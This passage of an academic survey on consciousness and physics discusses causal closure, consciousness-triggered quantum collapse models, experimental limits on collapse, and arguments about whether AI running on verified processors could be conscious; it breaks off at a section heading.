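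But the formula doesn't show that temperature does anything beyond what the molecules do. A physicist can just as easily use it to calculate the temperature from a count of the molecules. Similarly, if a psychophysical law linked each experience to a different brain state, one could calculate the brain state from the experience, but that would not show that the experience influenced the brain.

A mistaken theory of temperature gives a better test of the comparison. Someone might think that water's temperature is the total energy of its moving molecules rather than their average energy. A bath at 40°C has far more total energy than a cup of water at 60°C, so on this theory the bath is hotter. Physicists would reject the theory after lowering the cup into the bath, because heat would flow from the cup to the bath. Yet the mistaken theorist may agree with them about the path of every molecule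 and what every thermometer will read. Both theories would then meet the embedding condition, and by Kleiner and Hartmann's proof no experiment could distinguish them.

Physicists can still reject the mistaken theory because they use "temperature" for whatever determines which way heat flows. Total energy doesn't determine that, so the theorist has either made a false prediction or used the word for something else. The theorem therefore applies to temperature too, but it is harmless there because the concept of temperature is tied to temperature's effects. Functionalists think the concept of experience is similarly tied to the effects of experience, but many dualists and some physicalists disagree. Kleiner and Hartmann say their proof doesn't depend on any other metaphysical premises. That is true of the equations, but how much the result damages the science of consciousness depends on whether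 the functionalists are right.

### Whether closure is unscientific

Kleiner and Hartmann call an assumption unscientific if it implies that all theories obeying it are empirically indistinguishable. They present this as a modest standard, not a general account of what science is. Their theorem implies that closure fails this standard, so they conclude that researchers must abandon closure in both theory and experiment.

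A similar case in physics suggests that the standard is faulty. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics obey the assumption that the theory correctly predicts the result of every measurement. Bohmian mechanics does, and so does the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe. No experiment can distinguish two interpretations that fully obey this assumption, so by the same standard the assumption would be unscientific. But physicists have tested it in many experiments, and one failed prediction would refute it.

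Closure is testable in the same way. If neurons repeatedly fired when physics implied that they shouldn't, and nothing physical explained the difference, that would be strong evidence against closure. The theorem shows that data can't settle the choice between theories that obey closure, not that closure itself is untestable. Even if closure couldn't be tested, that wouldn't be evidence that it is false. If it is true, researchers who abandon it will produce theories that are wrong about the brain.

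Scientists also choose between theories on grounds other than data, such as simplicity. For example, simplicity counts against the law that red gives way to green at weekends, which appears in the discussion of Pauen. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi mention two other merits a theory of consciousness can have, namely that it applies to many kinds of system and answers several questions with the same mechanism.

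Such considerations can eliminate strange laws that nobody believes, but they are less helpful with theories that have real supporters. The second layer of representation in a higher-order theory may seem to count against it, but a workspace theorist has to say how widely the brain must broadcast information before it becomes conscious, and any exact number of receiving systems looks arbitrary. Physicists also have a reason to trust simple laws, because such laws have often predicted new results correctly. If closure holds, no law linking brains to experiences can build up such a record.

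Rejecting closure, which Kleiner and Hoel suggested as a way to make theories testable, would not remove the problem entirely. The proof doesn't depend on N containing the claims of natural science. It works for any two theories with the same account of physical events, even an account in which experience changes those events. Suppose two theorists agree that an experience delays the firing of a neuron by a millisecond, but one says it is an experience of red and the other says green. An experiment could confirm the delay, but its data would fit both theories equally well.

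## Theories in which consciousness changes physical events

Anyone who thinks experience changes physical events has to say where. Physicists and philosophers who hold this view usually choose quantum measurement, because the textbook account leaves out a step that consciousness could supply.

### The missing rule in quantum mechanics

A quantum system can be in a superposition. An electron, for example, can have two possible positions and no definite one. Textbooks give two laws for how such a state changes. The first, Schrödinger's equation, describes a smooth, deterministic change that never reduces a superposition to a single possibility. The second, collapse, is a random change that leaves only one possibility, with probabilities given by the Born rule. In the textbook account, collapse happens when someone measures the system, but the account doesn't define what counts as a measurement.

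Suppose an electron in a superposition of positions a and b enters a detector, and a woman reads the dial. If Schrödinger's equation is the only law, the detector ends up in a superposition of showing a and showing b, and the woman in a superposition of seeing a and seeing b. People always see one result, which suggests that the superposition collapses somewhere along the way. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that physicists can place the "cut", where collapse replaces Schrödinger's equation, at the detector, in the eye or further in without changing their predictions of what she sees. In 1961 Wigner placed it at consciousness. He imagined a friend who observes the result before Wigner asks about it. Without a collapse, the friend would be in a superposition until he answered. Wigner found this absurd because it implied that his friend had been in "suspended animation".

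In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, Chalmers and McQueen (2021) point out that two common objections to Wigner's idea that consciousness causes collapse depend on each other. Many physicists reject the idea because it leads to dualism, and many philosophers reject dualism because physics seems to be closed. If physicists don't know what causes collapse, the second objection is much weaker, and so is the first. This is a fair reply, but it only helps if collapse happens. It doesn't in the many-worlds interpretation or Bohmian mechanics, and in some other theories it happens spontaneously. Chalmers and McQueen say they are exploring the idea rather than endorsing it, and both have considerable sympathy for many-worlds.

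### Stapp's questions and Eccles's synapses

The physicist Henry Stapp proposed that consciousness collapses whatever quantity a person is observing, such as position or momentum. This theory needs a rule that determines which quantity is being observed. Stapp added a third process to von Neumann's two, in which the mind "asks a question of nature", and treated it as basic. Chalmers and McQueen think any theory of this kind will be complicated.

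In 1992 the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neuroscientist John Eccles suggested that consciousness acts on the brain at synapses. When a nerve impulse reaches a synapse, it sometimes releases a packet of chemical transmitter and sometimes doesn't. They proposed that a quantum event determines which happens, and that an intention to act raises the chance of release at many synapses at once. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, still count the earlier model that Eccles developed with the philosopher Karl Popper among the ways consciousness might have causal power.

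Beck and Eccles's proposal violates the chance form of closure, because the physical state of a synapse does not fully determine the chance that it releases neurotransmitter. If an intention raised that chance from 20 to 25 per cent at each of 10,000 synapses, the expected number of releases would rise from 2,000 to 2,500. Chance alone would rarely change the total by more than about 100, so the effect would be obvious to anyone who could record from all the synapses.

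### Experience that resists superposition

Chalmers and McQueen's central idea is that consciousness resists superposition. The electron's superposition spreads to the detector, the woman's eye and the early stages of her visual system. When it reaches the brain states that go with her experience, it would put her into a superposition of two experiences, but her experience instead settles into one of the two, and her brain, the detector and the electron settle with it. The model doesn't need a rule about what a person is observing, and it doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer or to keep delicate quantum states intact.

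In the simplest version, experience can never be in a superposition. Chalmers and McQueen show that this version fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement stops a system from changing. Under Schrödinger's equation, a system can pass from one definite state to another only through superpositions of the two. If it collapses soon after it starts to change, it nearly always returns to its original state.

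The arithmetic is simple for a system that would, if left alone, turn completely from state A into state B in one second. The chance that it is still in A after N evenly spaced measurements is

[cos²(90°/N)]ᴺ.

With one measurement at the end, the chance that the system stays in A is zero. With ten measurements it is 78 per cent, with 100 about 97.6 per cent, and with 1,000 about 99.75 per cent. A ban on superpositions has the same effect as continuous measurement, so the system would never leave A. If A is dreamless sleep and B is waking, nobody could ever wake up. If the early universe contained no consciousness, none could have developed later.

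### Gradual collapse

Chalmers and McQueen's solution is to allow superpositions of experience but make them unstable. They borrow the mathematics of continuous spontaneous localisation (CSL), a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle in which superpositions of matter collapse gradually and at random, without any measurement. Pearle compared the process to two gamblers, one with $60 and one with $40, who bet a dollar at a time on a coin toss until one has everything. The gambler who starts with $60 wins 60 per cent of such games. Likewise, a possibility that starts with a Born-rule chance of 60 per cent ends up as the only one left in 60 per cent of cases.

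In units that set Planck's constant aside, the general equation for such models is

dψ = [−iH dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − ½λ (A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ.

Here ψ is the quantum state, and the term with H is Schrödinger's equation. A is the quantity that resists superposition, ⟨A⟩ is its average in the present state, dW is a small random push, and λ sets the strength of the collapse. When A has a definite value, A − ⟨A⟩ is zero and only Schrödinger's equation remains. When the system is in a superposition of different values of A, the other two terms push it towards one of those values. A large λ would bring back the Zeno problem, while a small one would leave people in superpositions for long periods.

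In Pearle's theory, A is the density of mass at each place. Chalmers and McQueen replace it with the "Q-shape", which in integrated information theory represents the structure of an experience. A system's Q-shape assigns each subsystem a weight and two probability distributions, one for the system's past states and one for its future states. A system of two units has three subsystems, and a system of ten has 1,023. The rate of collapse depends on the distance between the Q-shapes in the superposition, and therefore on how different the experiences are, not on how much consciousness there is.

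The model is far from complete. It relies on a quantum version of integrated information theory that doesn't yet cover all physical systems. The states the model favours may not be ones in which ordinary objects have definite positions. The equation also assumes that all the states in a superposition belong to a single network with fixed wiring, so it can't yet describe a brain that has formed a new connection in one branch of a superposition but not in the other.

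The view also has to allow superposed experiences, which Wigner found absurd. Chalmers and McQueen distinguish these from double vision, in which someone says "I see it here and there". Someone in a superposition would say "I see it here" or "I see it there". They suggest that a superposition might be a strange experience that nobody can notice or report, especially if it is brief, and they count this as a significant drawback. Allowing brief superpositions of experience also weakens the original case for the view, because their strangeness is then no longer a reason to think that consciousness must collapse them.

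### A test on a quantum computer

Chalmers and McQueen think that experiments with quantum computers could soon test some versions of the model, because integrated information theory gives even very simple systems some consciousness. Their example is a pair of units that swap states at every step. Φ is 1 in both state 10 and state 00, but the two states have different Q-shapes. An experimenter could try to put the pair into a superposition of these states. Standard quantum mechanics predicts that the superposition would last as long as nothing disturbed it, while a version of the model with rapid collapse predicts that it would soon disappear.

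Experimenters can use interference to distinguish an intact superposition from a collapsed one. In an idealised experiment, they could recombine the two branches so that the intact superposition always gives result 1, while the collapsed one gives result 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the pair had collapsed each time, the probability of getting result 1 in 22 trials in a row would be about one in four million. A few dozen clean trials could therefore refute a version of the model that predicts complete collapse.

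In 2016 physicists built a quantum gate that swaps two bits or leaves them alone depending on a third, and put it into a superposition of doing both. That didn't refute the model, because the two bits didn't each affect the other, and such a system usually has a Φ of zero in integrated information theory. Chalmers and McQueen describe how physicists might create the required feedback with trapped ions. They write that it would be "foolhardy to bet against" superpositions surviving in larger and larger systems. A supporter of the model could respond that consciousness begins only above some value of Φ, that collapse is slow, or that integrated information theory is the wrong theory.

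The test can refute the model more easily than it can support it. A stray atom or photon can also destroy interference, so a lack of interference would be evidence of collapse only if the experimenters had ruled out every ordinary disturbance. Even then, they would know only that something about the system causes collapse. If an experience always accompanies a certain physical state, no experiment can show which of the two causes the collapse.

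### Okon and Sebastián's materialist version

In *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018), Okon and Sebastián developed a similar theory in response to an early presentation of Chalmers and McQueen's ideas. Their theory is compatible with materialism because, if consciousness is a physical property that Φ measures, a law by which Φ resists superposition adds nothing non-physical to the world. Such a law would change physics, but closure would still be true if "physical" means "fundamentally nonmental".

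In their equation, a superposition of two values of Φ, a and b, collapses at a rate proportional to λ(a − b)². If the difference between the values is a tenth as large, collapse takes a hundred times as long. If the values are equal, collapse never happens, which Chalmers and McQueen consider a fatal problem. Suppose a subject in a dark room looks at a screen that is in a superposition of showing blue and showing green. If the two experiences have the same Φ, she stays in a superposition of seeing blue and seeing green.

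Okon and Sebastián reply that each result also changes the subject's surroundings in countless ways, and that these changes affect her and make equal values of Φ extremely unlikely. Chalmers and McQueen answer that this doesn't help if the changes make no difference to her experience. Kent (2020), in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, defends using a single measure for humans and other animals. Brains are noisy, and blue and green call up different memories and emotions, so the values of Φ for seeing each colour should differ and keep changing. An experimenter might try to equalise them by making the green screen brighter, but nobody could calculate how much brighter.

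Kent makes a good case that the values would rarely be exactly equal. But nearly equal values could also be a problem, because the collapse rate depends on the square of the difference. Kent compares this with theories in which gravity causes collapse, where tiny differences between gravitational fields cause it quickly. He accepts that we would need a detailed model of a brain and experimental limits on λ to know whether the same is true of Φ.

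Chalmers and McQueen also object that Okon and Sebastián's model gives a causal role only to the amount of consciousness. The quality of an experience, such as whether it is of blue or green, would have no effects.

Okon and Sebastián discuss another difficulty, which is that a brain might have a single, definite experience of a chair as being in a superposition of two places. Φ would then have a definite value, so nothing would collapse. They argue that evolution favoured brains that track the world in one consistent way, since a brain that mixed several ways would get no reliable information. This may explain why a brain keeps to one way of perceiving, but not why ours perceives objects in definite places, which they accept is a contingent fact about human brains.

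### Kleiner's result about rejecting closure

Kleiner proved a result that limits the ways in which consciousness could change physics in quantum theory. Kleiner defines closure in terms of the physical histories a model allows. On this definition, a model of consciousness violates closure if and only if the physical evolution it implies matches that of a collapse model to leading order in time, meaning that the match covers the largest part of the change over a very short interval. Earlier theorems of this type applied only to systems whose next change depends only on their present state, and Kleiner's proof removes that restriction.

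The theorem is about the form of the equations, so it doesn't show that consciousness causes the collapse that happens in measurements. An apparent counterexample is a mind that acts as an extra force, like the varying g in Pitts's toy model, and so changes Schrödinger's equation without adding anything random. If the physical state didn't determine the force's strength, a physicist would have to average over the possible strengths, and averaging weakens interference much as collapse does. If the physical state did determine it, the model would contain no collapse, and the theorem would hold only if the model were counted as a collapse model anyway or excluded by assumption.

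For someone who rejects closure, the practical lesson is that experiments on collapse may be relevant even to a theory that never mentions measurement.

### Triggering collapse and biasing its result

In Chalmers and McQueen's model, consciousness triggers collapse, but the probabilities of the outcomes still follow the Born rule. If a person's brain is in an equal superposition of starting to say "red" and starting to say "blue", she will say "red" in about half of such cases. The proportion would be the same if the physical state that accompanies her experience caused the collapse by itself. Chalmers and McQueen accept that "quantum zombies", whose brain states cause collapse without any experience, would behave exactly as people do. They reply that experience is the actual cause in our world, and that it may explain why we do one definite thing.

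Dualists who adopt this model therefore end up in a similar position to Saad. A non-physical experience causes physical events, but anyone who knew the physical state and the rule for collapse could work out the chances of every physical event without referring to the experience. Strong closure is then false, but the version of closure that doesn't mention causes may still be true if the rule for collapse counts as a physical law. Unlike Saad's theory, the model predicts new physical events, because interference disappears where current physics predicts that it will remain. The model therefore falls on one side of Carroll's dilemma, since it modifies the central equation of the Core Theory.

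Collapse can affect behaviour even when it obeys the Born rule. In the Zeno example, ten measurements raise the chance of staying in state A from zero to 78 per cent, though each obeys the rule. Stapp used this effect to explain willpower, suggesting that a person holds an intention in place by asking nature the same question in quick succession. But a physical process that caused collapse equally often would have the same effect. Triggering collapse also doesn't answer James's question about why pain goes with avoidance, because a pleasant feeling that caused collapse in the same way would lead to the same behaviour.

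Biasing would give experience a stronger role. Chalmers and McQueen mention that experiences of choosing might make intelligent actions more likely than the Born rule predicts. They find this unattractive because it gives up the simplicity of quantum mechanics, but they think current evidence doesn't rule it out. Beck and Eccles's proposal also involves biasing. Experimenters could test for biasing by counting outcomes, without detecting interference.

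They would need to count a very large number. Suppose physics gives a certain synapse a chance of exactly 0.500 of releasing transmitter, and a wish to move raises it to 0.501. In n trials the proportion of releases typically varies by about 0.5/√n, which is its standard deviation. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only when a result is at least five standard deviations, or "five sigma", from what existing theory predicts. That requires

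0.001 = 5 × 0.5/√n, so n = 6,250,000.

At one trial a second, this would take 72 days without a break, and the experiment would still have only an even chance of success, because the measured proportion would be as likely to fall below 0.501 as above it. A 90 per cent chance of reaching five sigma would require nearly 10 million trials. The experimenters also wouldn't know in advance that the synapse's normal chance of release was 0.500, so they would have to measure it with and without the wish, which takes 12.5 million trials of each kind. Slight fatigue in the synapse during the experiment could easily change its chance of release by more than 0.001.

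Larger effects are much easier to find. A shift from 0.500 to 0.510 would take 62,500 trials if the normal chance were known.

### Froese's irruption theory and Libet's isolated cortex

Tom Froese, a cognitive scientist, has proposed looking for a change in variability instead of a shift towards a particular outcome. According to his irruption theory, a person's motives affect her body in a way that no physical description can capture, so their influence appears in physical measurements as activity that is harder to predict. *Irruption and Absorption* (Froese, 2024) treats the connection between mind and matter as a "black box" and adds a process in the other direction, in which perception absorbs physical variability. Froese suggests that this absorption might explain why a neuron responds to a complicated pattern of inputs by either firing or not firing, which discards most of the information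 it receives.

A neuron that fires on 10 per cent of occasions, independently each time, carries 0.47 bits of uncertainty per occasion, and one that fires on 20 per cent carries 0.72. Suppose physics implied a rate of 10 per cent, but the uncertainty rose to 0.72 bits whenever the person acted deliberately. The neuron would then fire at a rate that physics didn't predict, which would violate the chance form of closure. If physics already predicted the higher rate for deliberate action, the extra variability would be ordinary chance and there would be no irruption to explain.

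Irruption theory could fail in at least two ways. Brain activity might be at least as predictable during deliberate movements as during similar movements that an experimenter causes with an electrode. Or any extra variability during deliberate movements might disappear as measurements improved. For example, a model based on 100 recorded neurons might leave 30 per cent of the variation unexplained during deliberate movements and 20 per cent during the others. If recording another 1,000 neurons reduced both figures to 5 per cent, the original difference would have been due to ordinary neural activity that the first recordings missed.

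A positive result would be hard to interpret. Deliberate action probably involves more of the brain than a twitch does, so more of its causes would go unrecorded. Unless Froese's theory predicts how much variability a motive should add, any unexplained variability can be attributed to the mind by supporters and to unmeasured neurons by critics.

Benjamin Libet, a neurophysiologist known for his experiments on the timing of decisions, proposed a more direct test in 1994. He suggested that brain activity produces a "conscious mental field" that can affect neurons without using nerve connections. To test this, a surgeon would cut all the nerve connections between a small slab of cortex and the rest of a patient's brain but keep the slab alive by leaving its blood supply intact. Libet had in mind patients who were already due to have that tissue removed. The experimenter would stimulate the slab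 and ask whether the patient felt anything. The patient could also try to change the slab's electrical activity at will.

If the patient reported a feeling whenever the slab was active, some influence would have crossed the cut. The experimenters would then have to rule out leaking electric currents, chemicals diffusing through the tissue and changes in blood flow, all of which are physical. A negative result would count against Libet's field, provided that the slab still worked as it did before the operation. It wouldn't count against Beck and Eccles or Chalmers and McQueen, whose theories don't imply that experience can cross a gap between neurons. Nobody seems to have done the experiment.

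### The evidence in 2026

The best evidence about collapse comes from matter that nobody expects to be conscious. *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (2025) reports interference in sodium particles that each contained more than 7,000 atoms, compared with about 2,000 in the largest molecules that Chalmers and McQueen could cite. If having a definite position were a conscious state, and superpositions of such states collapsed quickly, these particles wouldn't interfere.

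Physicists have also tightened the limits on spontaneous collapse, in which matter collapses without consciousness playing a role. In 1986 Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed that each particle collapses about 10⁻¹⁶ times a second, or once in roughly 300 million years. An object with about 10²⁷ particles, as many as a brain, would then undergo around 10¹¹ collapses a second, so it would never stay in two places for long. In CSL, the continuous version, collapse constantly jostles matter, which makes charged particles give off radiation.

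In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) looked for this radiation with an underground dark-matter detector in Italy containing several tonnes of liquid xenon. They found no sign of it in X-rays between 1,000 and 140,000 electron volts. The result improved previous limits on the standard version of CSL by a factor of about a hundred and, for the first time, excluded parameter values in the originally proposed range.

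The same data bear on the idea that gravity causes collapse, which the physicists Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose developed independently. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff think that this collapse causes consciousness, not the reverse. Diósi's equations include a length, R₀, that sets how finely the theory resolves the positions of masses, and a smaller R₀ implies more radiation. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) gives about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres as the most natural value for a germanium crystal. An experiment in 2021 showed that R₀ must be at least eleven times that value, and the xenon data raised the minimum eightfold, to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, stress that this excludes one version of his equations. Penrose has never specified how collapse unfolds, so his estimate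 of how long a superposition lasts remains untested.

These limits also assume that the random pushes include very high frequencies. If they stop at a lower frequency, matter can collapse without emitting X-rays. *Precision tests of nonlinear and stochastic modifications of quantum mechanics* (2026) counts three kinds of measurement as robust against such a cut-off: those from a vibrating cantilever, from cold atoms and from LISA Pathfinder, a spacecraft that tested technology for detecting gravitational waves. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) proposes another such measurement, using two cooled, electrically charged nanospheres.

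None of this directly tests the idea that consciousness causes collapse. A theory on which only conscious systems collapse predicts no radiation from liquid xenon, unless it counts xenon as conscious. Chalmers and McQueen note that collapse tends to produce excess heat, and that one proposal is to look for it in a German cave that stays at 9°C all year. They think such heat would be much harder to find in a living brain, which produces plenty of its own. The new limits do indirectly weaken the case for consciousness causing collapse, because each failed search for collapse gives physicists more reason to prefer interpretations without it.

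Kent once thought spontaneous-collapse models the most promising approach, but now considers the best-studied ones very likely wrong. He thinks it would be "a little conspiratorial" if the models' parameters happened to have exactly the values that experimenters can't yet test. But his estimate of 0.2 for the probability of new laws connected with consciousness doesn't depend on those models.

Nobody has found an anomaly in living tissue that physics can't explain, but this rules out only effects large enough for physiologists to have detected. If an event normally happens half the time, a shift of five percentage points would reach five sigma in 2,500 recorded trials, but a shift of a tenth of a point would be indistinguishable from noise. Experiments Kent considers worth doing include searches for unexpected outputs from quantum computers, studies of living organisms, and versions of Bell's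 experiment in which two people far apart directly observe the results. Bell's experiment measures pairs of particles whose results match more closely than any theory of purely local causes allows. If collapse requires a conscious observer, it may matter whether a person or only a machine has registered each result before a signal could travel between the two sides.

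## What follows for computers if consciousness makes a physical difference

If experience changes physical events in brains, the way engineers build computers may prevent computers from having experiences. Engineers design processors so that nothing outside the design affects a calculation. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, combined these two ideas into a proof of the claim in their title. The published version, *The case for neurons* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2024), keeps the theorem but says that the paper does not establish the theorem's main assumption.

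### A loaded car

That assumption is that consciousness is "dynamically relevant". Kleiner and Ludwig explain the term with a theory that predicts a car's path from the forces on its steering wheel and pedals. A heavy box in the boot changes the path, perhaps enough to tip the car over in a sharp swerve. The colour of the seats doesn't change it. Relative to this theory, the load is dynamically relevant and the seat colour isn't. Similarly, consciousness is dynamically relevant if a conscious system evolves differently from the way a reference theory that leaves out consciousness says it will. In symbols, if k_T is the course of events according to the reference theory T, and k_M is the course according to a theory of consciousness M, described in T's terms, then

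k_M ≠ k_T whenever the system is conscious.

This condition is demanding because it applies to every conscious system. An interactionist who thinks experience affects neurons only when someone makes an effort would reject it, because on that view a person could passively watch a red lamp while her neurons did just what physics implies.

Kleiner and Ludwig's main reason for accepting dynamical relevance concerns subjects' reports of what they experience. Suppose a subject presses a button to say whether she consciously saw a briefly flashed picture, while electrodes record her brain activity. If neither the press nor the recording depends on whether she was conscious of the picture, the experiment can't support any theory of consciousness. In 2023 Kleiner and Ludwig called this reason "very good, if not compelling". A year later they said only that it made dynamical relevance plausible.

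The reason is weaker than it looks, because "depends on" has two meanings here. For an identity theorist, the press depends on the experience because the experience is one of the brain events that lead to it. Yet those brain events can happen exactly as physics predicts.

Kleiner and Ludwig also say that if consciousness violates closure, it must be dynamically relevant, because a cause makes a difference to what happens. Saad's dualism is a counterexample. On his theory, a pain, rather than a brain state, causes a wince, so closure is false, but the brain state would otherwise have caused the same wince.

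### How engineers keep a processor to its specification

Kleiner and Ludwig summarise the argument informally as follows:

1. The verification of processors excludes or suppresses anything that would change their computation.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, something changes that system's computation.
3. AI systems run on processors.
4. So if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious.

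A processor's specification lists what each instruction must do, such as adding two numbers and storing the sum. Before manufacture, engineers check the design against this list with simulations, mathematical proofs and hardware that imitates the planned chip. They must allow for quantum effects, because electrons can tunnel through a transistor's thin insulating layer and cause a leakage current. After manufacture, they test the chips electrically, run programs on them and look for the causes of any failures.

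Digital circuits also remove small disturbances as they run. Suppose a circuit treats any voltage below 0.3 volts as a 0 and any voltage above 0.7 volts as a 1. If something raises a 0 from 0.02 to 0.05 volts, the next gate still reads it as a 0 and passes on a clean signal. Larger disturbances can flip a stored bit, so some memories keep extra bits to detect and repair errors. The simplest method is to store three copies of each bit and use the majority value. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping, the chance that at least two flip is about three in a trillion.

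Verification is imperfect, but Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that the imperfections are enough to let consciousness affect what a computer does. The remaining errors are mostly random, whereas they expect the effects of consciousness to be systematic. Majority voting may miss systematic effects, because it works best against independent errors and a systematic influence could flip two copies together. But such an influence would also be easier to notice.

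A more serious doubt is whether verifying single chips also verifies the whole AI system they make up. Kleiner and Ludwig argue that it does, because the output of one processor is the input of the next. But an emergentist like Broad could suppose that consciousness appears only when thousands of processors work together, and then acts on them. Tests of single chips wouldn't reveal this, just as collider experiments don't test what electrons do in a conscious brain.

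People could still look for the effect in the working system. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, but a program typically supplies the random numbers, so a second machine with the same starting number and the same order of operations should produce the same text. If the texts kept differing and no ordinary fault explained it, that would be evidence against closure.

### Effects too small to change a bit

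Suppose that an AI system's experience raises certain voltages from 0.02 to 0.05 volts and does nothing else. Its electrons move differently, so consciousness is dynamically relevant, but every 0 is still a 0. The informal argument fails here because a conscious system would compute exactly as specified. The formal theorem is meant to cover this case. It takes quantum theory as the theory underlying all the others, and the proof goes roughly like this:

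1. Suppose an AI system is conscious. By dynamical relevance, its electrons don't move exactly as quantum theory alone implies.
2. By verification, it carries out the same computation as it would if its electrons did move that way.
3. Whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation.
4. So the system would also be conscious if its electrons moved exactly as quantum theory implies.
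5. Dynamical relevance rules this out, so the system is not conscious.

A lemma extends the result to cases in which consciousness makes a difference at a higher level, such as biology, because two courses of events that differ in their biology must also differ in their particles.

The argument relies mostly on the claim that consciousness depends only on the computation. Kleiner and Ludwig derive this claim from what they think people mean when they ask whether an AI system is conscious, and they call their definition "a very weak condition". But someone could consistently hold that the machine is conscious at 0.05 volts and not at 0.02, even though the computation is the same. Supporters of integrated information theory already deny that the computation determines whether a system is conscious, because they think consciousness depends on the causal structure of the hardware.

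If we reject the claim, the machine may be conscious, but its experience still can't affect anything it writes. Kleiner and Ludwig similarly conclude from their theorem that if an AI system says it is conscious, this can't be because it is conscious.

### The same system without consciousness

Kleiner and Ludwig say that physicalists can accept dynamical relevance too, because it concerns what consciousness does, not what it is. One of their examples is a theory in which consciousness is a physical cognitive function that an unconscious system would lack.

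Suppose the function of consciousness is to broadcast information to many processes. A program with a broadcasting step may give different answers from a program without one, so consciousness makes a difference. But a processor running the program with that step does exactly what its specification requires, so engineers have no deviation to suppress. The physical theory that predicts the processor's behaviour already takes the broadcasting into account.

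Whether a conscious computer would have to break its specification therefore depends on what one imagines when one imagines the same system without consciousness.

| View | The system without consciousness | Would a conscious computer depart from its specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | One that doesn't carry out the function | No |
| Identity theory | One in a different physical state | No |
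| Epiphenomenalism | One in the same physical state with no experience | No |
| Russellian monism | One with the same structure and a different inner nature | No |
| Interactionism | One on which no experience acts | Yes, if the experience changes its bits |
| Broad's emergentism | One whose parts follow the laws for simpler arrangements | Yes, if the extra laws change its bits |

The 2024 version tries to accommodate physicalists by comparing a theory of consciousness with a "reference theory", which could be a neuroscientific theory of only those brain functions that work without consciousness. A brain that broadcasts information would depart from a reference theory that left out broadcasting. But the proof also assumes that every reference theory agrees with quantum theory about what happens. Quantum theory covers the particles involved in broadcasting too, so a theory that omits broadcasting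 doesn't agree with it. The brain can depart from the incomplete theory without departing from quantum theory, and the proof then fails.

When a reviewer asked about views on which certain physical states entail consciousness, Kleiner and Ludwig replied that dynamical relevance concerns only how a system changes over time. It doesn't cover cases in which consciousness is an enabling condition for a physical state, or in which one grounds the other. The restriction is sensible, but it makes it hard to see why they still think global workspace theory implies dynamical relevance. Their reason is that organisms with a workspace process information differently from organisms without one, which is true even if every neuron in the workspace obeys ordinary physics.

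### Analogue, neuromorphic and quantum hardware

The theorem applies only to hardware that engineers hold to a fixed computation. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that engineers design digital computers to ignore the analogue properties of their circuits, whereas brains use such properties. For example, the exact timing of nerve impulses may matter for smell. If consciousness requires analogue processing, digital computers can't be conscious, but neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate neurons, might be.

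Suppose an analogue circuit adds two voltages with a permitted error of 1 per cent. An influence that changed the sum by half a per cent could affect later results, whereas a digital gate would remove a change that small. This does not show that any such influence exists. As far as anyone knows, electrons obey the same laws in analogue circuits as in digital ones.

Brains also turn continuous quantities into separate steps. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, note that nerve impulses are all-or-nothing and synapses release transmitter in packets. The more important difference is that chip designers keep voltages well away from the thresholds, while a slight extra input can make a neuron close to its threshold fire.

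Ma and Kanai leave open whether the theorem's conclusion about digital chips is correct. They propose that if consciousness is computational, it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on how an observer labels them. For example, whether a voltage opens a gate is a physical fact, even though calling that voltage "1" is a convention. A chip could have this kind of causal organisation while following its specification perfectly. They think a standard chatbot falls short in another way, because its internal activity doesn't continue from one session to the next.

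Kleiner and Ludwig also consider chips that engineers verify to produce random outputs with fixed probabilities. If such a chip should output 1 half the time, consciousness could select the individual outputs but couldn't make 1 more likely when the system wanted a 1. They doubt this is enough freedom for the systematic effects they expect consciousness to have. Quantum computers might leave more room for these effects if consciousness causes wave function collapse. If it doesn't, verifying that a quantum computer follows quantum theory would probably exclude the effects of consciousness there too.

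### Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's two levels

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025, revised 2026), try to show how consciousness can have effects without any departure from physics. They use the same two-level system to argue that closure can be false in a deterministic world. Its lower level consists of neurons and synapses, which form networks that each compute a function. The upper level arranges some of these functions into an equation, and feedback adjusts the networks until the equation holds.

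In a small example, network X adds 3 to any number and network Y adds 1. The upper level requires X to undo Y, so that a number sent through both comes out unchanged. At first it comes out 4 too high. Feedback lowers the amount each network adds by 2, so X now adds 1 and Y subtracts 1. If the upper level then requires the two networks to give the same output, feedback moves both amounts to 0. Changing the equation has changed the networks through ordinary physical processes alone.

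Ohmura and Kuniyoshi count the change of equation as a cause because someone could change the neurons by intervening on it. Consciousness itself acts indirectly in this model. In *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026), the neural activity that goes with an experience influences the mechanism that selects equations, and the new equation changes other neurons through feedback. The paper compares the gradual adjustment of neurons to quick, intuitive thinking, and the switch between equations to slow, deliberate thinking.

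Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that artificial neural networks can simulate the feedback, so a verified processor could run the model without deviation. Consciousness would then have effects in their sense without being dynamically relevant relative to physics. They think consciousness requires control between levels, but don't claim that every computer with such control would be conscious.

In the model, a non-physical experience still has no influence, and Ohmura and Kuniyoshi deliberately set aside the question of whether felt qualities have effects of their own.

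### Rejecting or accepting closure

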